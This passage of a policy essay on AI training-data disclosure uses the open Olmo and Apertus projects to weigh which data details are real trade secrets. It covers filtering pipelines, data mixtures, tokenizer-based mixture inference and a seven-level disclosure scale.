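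Concern about being copied or sued doesn't explain Anthropic's "billions of tokens" or the missing dates, since a more precise figure and the dates would have helped almost nobody copy or sue the company. A simpler explanation is that the statements took little effort to write and nobody had enforced the act. Goodwin noted in January that many developers seemed to be waiting to see what the largest companies published, so a statement with little detail from OpenAI or Anthropic could easily become the standard for everyone else.

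Protecting trade secrets is therefore a good reason to withhold a cleaning method or the name of an exclusive archive's seller, but a poor reason to avoid a yes-or-no question about copyright or to give a figure that is far too low. California could separate these cases by adding SB 53's redaction rule to AB 2013. A developer would then have to answer the simple items plainly, and to mark and explain any omission of a source's name.

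## Olmo and Apertus: models whose training data is public

xAI argued in court that describing its datasets would give competitors an advantage. Two non-commercial projects have published the data itself, and one of them has also measured how much many of its choices helped. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, makes the Olmo models. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, make Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Their work gives a rough idea of which details about training data are worth keeping secret.

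### What the two projects publish

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025. Along with the weights, it published the text it trained on at each stage, the larger pools it chose that text from, the code that filtered them, and copies of the model saved during training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) explains how the model was built. The main training data comes to 5.9 trillion tokens, and the larger model has 32 billion parameters. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry names and links to the datasets, which anyone can download.

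Ai2's newest language models are much smaller. *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 30, 2026, presents five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, trained on up to 5.3 trillion tokens. Ai2 released their data and code, along with 1,707 copies saved during training, which researchers can use to see when a model learns a particular skill.

Apertus comes in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On its *Apertus* page, the Swiss AI Initiative promises documented data, code and methods and cites more than 1,000 languages, whereas Ai2 kept only English web pages for Olmo 3. The first version of Apertus, from September 2025, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. For version 1.5, the developers trained the small model on another 4 trillion tokens and the large one on another 2 trillion, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*. They chose datasets with fully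 permissive licences and gave extra weight to law, medicine and science.

The projects treat opt-outs differently. Ai2's own crawler obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner tells crawlers what they may collect, and it doesn't bypass paywalls. But about three-quarters of Olmo 3's main data comes from Common Crawl, and the cleaning steps that Ettinger and colleagues list for those pages don't include a check for later opt-outs. The Apertus developers apply opt-outs retroactively, as Swisscom (2025), a project partner, noted at the launch. If a newspaper blocked AI crawlers in 2025, the developers would also drop its articles collected in 2020.

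### How they compare with closed models

Both projects are well behind the frontier. The main training of the larger Olmo 3 model took about 10^24 operations (by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token), or 1% of the threshold in California's SB 53. Ai2 puts the cost of the whole run at about $2.75 million.

Olmo 3.1, an improved version from December 2025, scored 78% on AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition. Qwen 3, a downloadable model of the same size, scored 71% after training on about six times as many tokens, though Qwen beat Olmo on most other tests. OpenAI had reported almost 95% for GPT-5 in August 2025, and its models have improved a great deal since. The first version of Apertus 70B, which its developers had not trained to reason step by step, scored 0.1%. Ibrahim (2026) reported in *One year on* that Apertus had passed four million downloads but that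 weaknesses on key tasks still limited its competitiveness.

### How Ai2 turned web pages into training data

Ai2 started with 104 releases of Common Crawl, and most of the work consisted of throwing pages away.

| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Collect everything up to December 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| Remove spam, adult sites, very short or repetitive pages, and pages not in English | 38.8 billion |
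| Remove exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Remove near-copies, such as one article on several sites | 9.8 billion |
| Cut out passages that recur across pages, such as menus and footers | 9.7 billion |
| Choose pages for training | 3.2 billion |

Ai2 trained the model on only about one page in 80. For the final selection, it used software to sort the pages into 24 topics and grade their quality, then discarded the worst pages in each topic and repeated the best ones up to seven times.

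Ai2 also collected 238 million PDFs, mostly from academic sites. It removed those that linked sensitive details to a person, unless they were a type of document meant for the public. This rule excluded bank statements but allowed conference papers that listed their authors' names and employers.

The next decision was how much of each source to use.

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens used | Share of the mixture |
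|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Scientific PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Web pages about mathematics | 34 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Papers with their original formulas | 21 billion | 51 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.04% |

The model saw the code about three times over, which is why Ai2 used more tokens than it had.

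To choose the proportions, Ai2 trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture, and tested them all. It then fitted a formula that predicts test results from the proportions, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted results. It limited how often any source could repeat, because repetition soon stops helping.

After this main stage, Ai2 trained the model on another 100 billion tokens, more than half of them synthetic. For example, it had GPT-4o mini turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions and Qwen3 rewrite web pages about mathematics. Ai2 used small, valuable datasets in this stage because they would make little difference among the trillions of tokens in the main one. It then trained the model on long documents so that it could handle 65,000 tokens at once instead of 8,000. Ai2 finished by training the model on examples of good answers and using reinforcement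 learning.

### How much filtering and mixture change the results

Ettinger and colleagues report the largest effects in the 100-billion-token stage. They trained the model on two deliberately lopsided mixtures and compared the results with those from the final mixture. The scores are averages over groups of tests.

| Mixture | Mathematics | Code | Multiple choice outside science | Reading and general questions |
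|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematics, code or reasoning data | 27.5 | 11.9 | 78.1 | 72.5 |
| Mostly mathematics, code and reasoning | 60.8 | 35.6 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| Final | 57.3 | 31.2 | 77.4 | 73.1 |

The choice of mixture more than doubled the mathematics score but lowered the score on general multiple-choice questions by about 8 points. Chance can't explain such a large gain in mathematics, because when Ai2 ran this stage twice on the 32-billion-parameter model and changed only the random starting conditions, the mathematics scores differed by about 1.3 points.

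Adjusting the proportions of topics within ordinary web text made less difference. In a test on models with a billion parameters, the chosen proportions improved predictions of correct answers by an average of 0.056 bits per byte, which makes a model about 1.5 times as likely to give a correct answer ten characters long. Results got slightly worse on 13 of the 54 tasks.

Strict filtering also raised scores. Ai2 crawled a set of scientific and educational sites and kept only the best 2.8% of what it found. Adding those pages rather than ordinary web pages raised scores by about 2 points in mathematics and in both groups of multiple-choice tests. Those gains are not much larger than the random variation, but gains in all three groups are less likely to be due to chance.

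Ai2 revised the mixture for this stage over five rounds. Between the first and the last, the mathematics score rose from 47.4 to 57.1 and the overall average from 49.7 to 53.1.

### What happened when Ai2 copied a recipe

Ai2 also used a method that another group had published. That group had released SwallowMath, a dataset of mathematics pages rewritten by a Llama model, along with the prompt it used. The dataset came with licence restrictions, so Ai2 applied the same prompt to the same source with Qwen3 instead.

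The original dataset had raised Ai2's scores on two mathematics tests by 16.0 and 24.5 points. The copy raised them by 18.5 and 27.4 points, perhaps partly because it was larger. The copy of a similar code dataset at first produced a gain of only 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the original, and matched the original's gain only when Ai2 used more of the copy.

A competitor that has a prompt and knows which pages to apply it to can apparently get most of the benefit without the original data. A developer could therefore plausibly call the prompt a trade secret, but not the mere fact that it uses synthetic data.

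### What a tokenizer gives away

Outsiders can sometimes work out part of a training data mixture that a company has kept secret. In *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), Hayase and colleagues did this from tokenizers, which split text into tokens, the units a model processes. Many companies publish their tokenizers because customers need to count tokens.

A developer usually builds a tokenizer by starting with single characters (strictly, bytes) and repeatedly merging the most common neighbouring pair in a sample of text. If "t" and "h" appear together most often, "th" becomes the first new unit. The published list of merges keeps their order, so if pairs typical of Russian come early, the sample must have contained a lot of Russian. Hayase and colleagues took samples of many languages and kinds of text, and calculated in what proportions they would best reproduce the order of the merges.

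Researchers estimated that about 60% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code, and that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's was in languages other than English. OpenAI had published neither figure.

But the method reveals the sample used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the data used to train the model. For example, Ai2 adapted Olmo 3's tokenizer from the one OpenAI used for GPT-3.5. An outsider applying the method to Olmo 3 would probably conclude that most of its training data was code, but code makes up only about 7% of the data in the main training stage. The method also can't identify individual websites or reveal how a company filtered them.

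This kind of inference therefore weakens the case for hiding broad facts, such as roughly how multilingual the data is, but it reveals little about filters or prompts.

### What a competitor would pay to know

A good data mixture is valuable, but its proportions may not be a valuable secret, because a competitor may be able to find good proportions with little computing power. Ai2's rule of thumb is to train five tiny models for each category of data, so choosing proportions for 24 web topics takes about 120 models. Training all of them takes roughly one sixteen-thousandth of the computing power of the main training run.

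One company's data proportions may also work badly for another. Ai2 repeated its code three times partly because it had so little, and it got a different mixture when it optimised for coding instead of general knowledge. The topic proportions it chose for the main stage of training brought no improvement when it tried them in the next stage. If a mixture doesn't help in both stages of training the same model, a competitor with different data can't expect much from copying it.

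Experimental results are harder to replace. Ai2 considered 25 sources of mathematics data, ran more than 80 trials and kept five sources. A competitor that knew which five, and how Ai2 made them, could skip most of that work. It would also benefit from knowing what failed. For instance, Ai2 tried five kinds of synthetic text from one existing collection and found four worse than natural text.

Ai2 has published all this, so every company already has a good recipe for free, and a closed developer's own recipe is valuable only to the extent that it improves on Ai2's. That improvement could still be large, because the leading models are far better than Olmo, but outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from data and how much from computing power.

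### Seven levels of description

The table runs from the vaguest description of training data to the fullest. The sentences are invented ones for Larkspur's Heron 3.

| Level | Example | What a competitor gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A label | "We trained Heron 3 on publicly available data." | Nothing |
| 2. Kinds and amounts | "Heron 3 learned from about 15 trillion tokens of web pages, code, books and scientific papers. About 3% of the text is in Portuguese." | Almost nothing |
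| 3. Named public sources | "The web pages come from Common Crawl's releases up to June 2026 and from our own crawler, which obeys robots.txt." | Little, since it can collect the same pages |
| 4. A search page | "Enter a web domain or book title to see whether we used it." | A little, one query at a time |
| 5. Proportions | "The main mixture was 76% web pages, 14% scientific papers, 7% code and 3% mathematics." | A starting point that it could find through its own tests |
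| 6. The recipe | "We repeated the best 5% of pages seven times, and finished with 6 billion tokens of mathematics pages rewritten with the prompt below." | Months of experiments |
| 7. The full corpus and code | "Download all the data, and the programs that prepared it, here." | Nearly everything except the computing power |

I would put the line between levels 5 and 6 for data that anyone can collect. Up to level 5, a competitor mostly learns things it already knows or could easily find out, but at level 6 it gets the results of work it would otherwise have to repeat.

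However, because Larkspur's engine repair logs are an exclusive source, naming their sellers at level 3 could hurt the company more than publishing all its proportions at level 5. Larkspur would also have to leave the logs out of the search page.

Most of the readers discussed so far, including the hospital and the owner of the local-history site, need nothing beyond level 4. The EU's template covers parts of levels 2 and 3, plus a list of the largest domains, so developers could disclose much more before reaching level 6.

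Level 7 mainly benefits researchers. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a team that traced Olmo's social reasoning to its training data and found that writing rich in dialogue had an outsized influence. Ai2 reported in September that the research company Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes.

A public corpus also lets outsiders check whether test questions leaked into the training data. Ettinger and colleagues found many leaked questions in existing datasets they had planned to use, including all of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Scores on some other tests fell after they removed the leaked questions, which suggests that the earlier scores were too high, but the model's score on GSM8K rose. Readers of a closed model's system card have to trust that the developer ran a similar check.

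### Why companies may value secrecy more

Ai2 and the Swiss institutions lose little by publishing. Ai2 tells job applicants that "we're not here to make profits" (Ai2), and it leads an open AI project for which the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia awarded $152 million (Ai2 (2025)). Ai2 hopes competitors will copy Olmo's recipe, whereas a commercial developer may lose customers to a company that copies its recipe.

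The same detail is also worth more to a company that spends more on training. If a better filter cut training costs by 5%, Ai2 would save about $140,000 on a run like Olmo 3's. A company spending $500 million on a run would save $25 million, and would have good reason to keep the filter secret. Results from small models also may not hold at the frontier, where different secrets could be useful.

Olmo and Apertus don't provide evidence of how much an exclusive data licence is worth, because the first version of Apertus used only publicly available data and Olmo 3's main sources are also public. Many commercial developers also train on licensed archives and customers' chats, which they couldn't publish without breaking contracts or exposing private conversations. Level 7 is therefore unrealistic for those parts of their data, whatever that data's commercial value.
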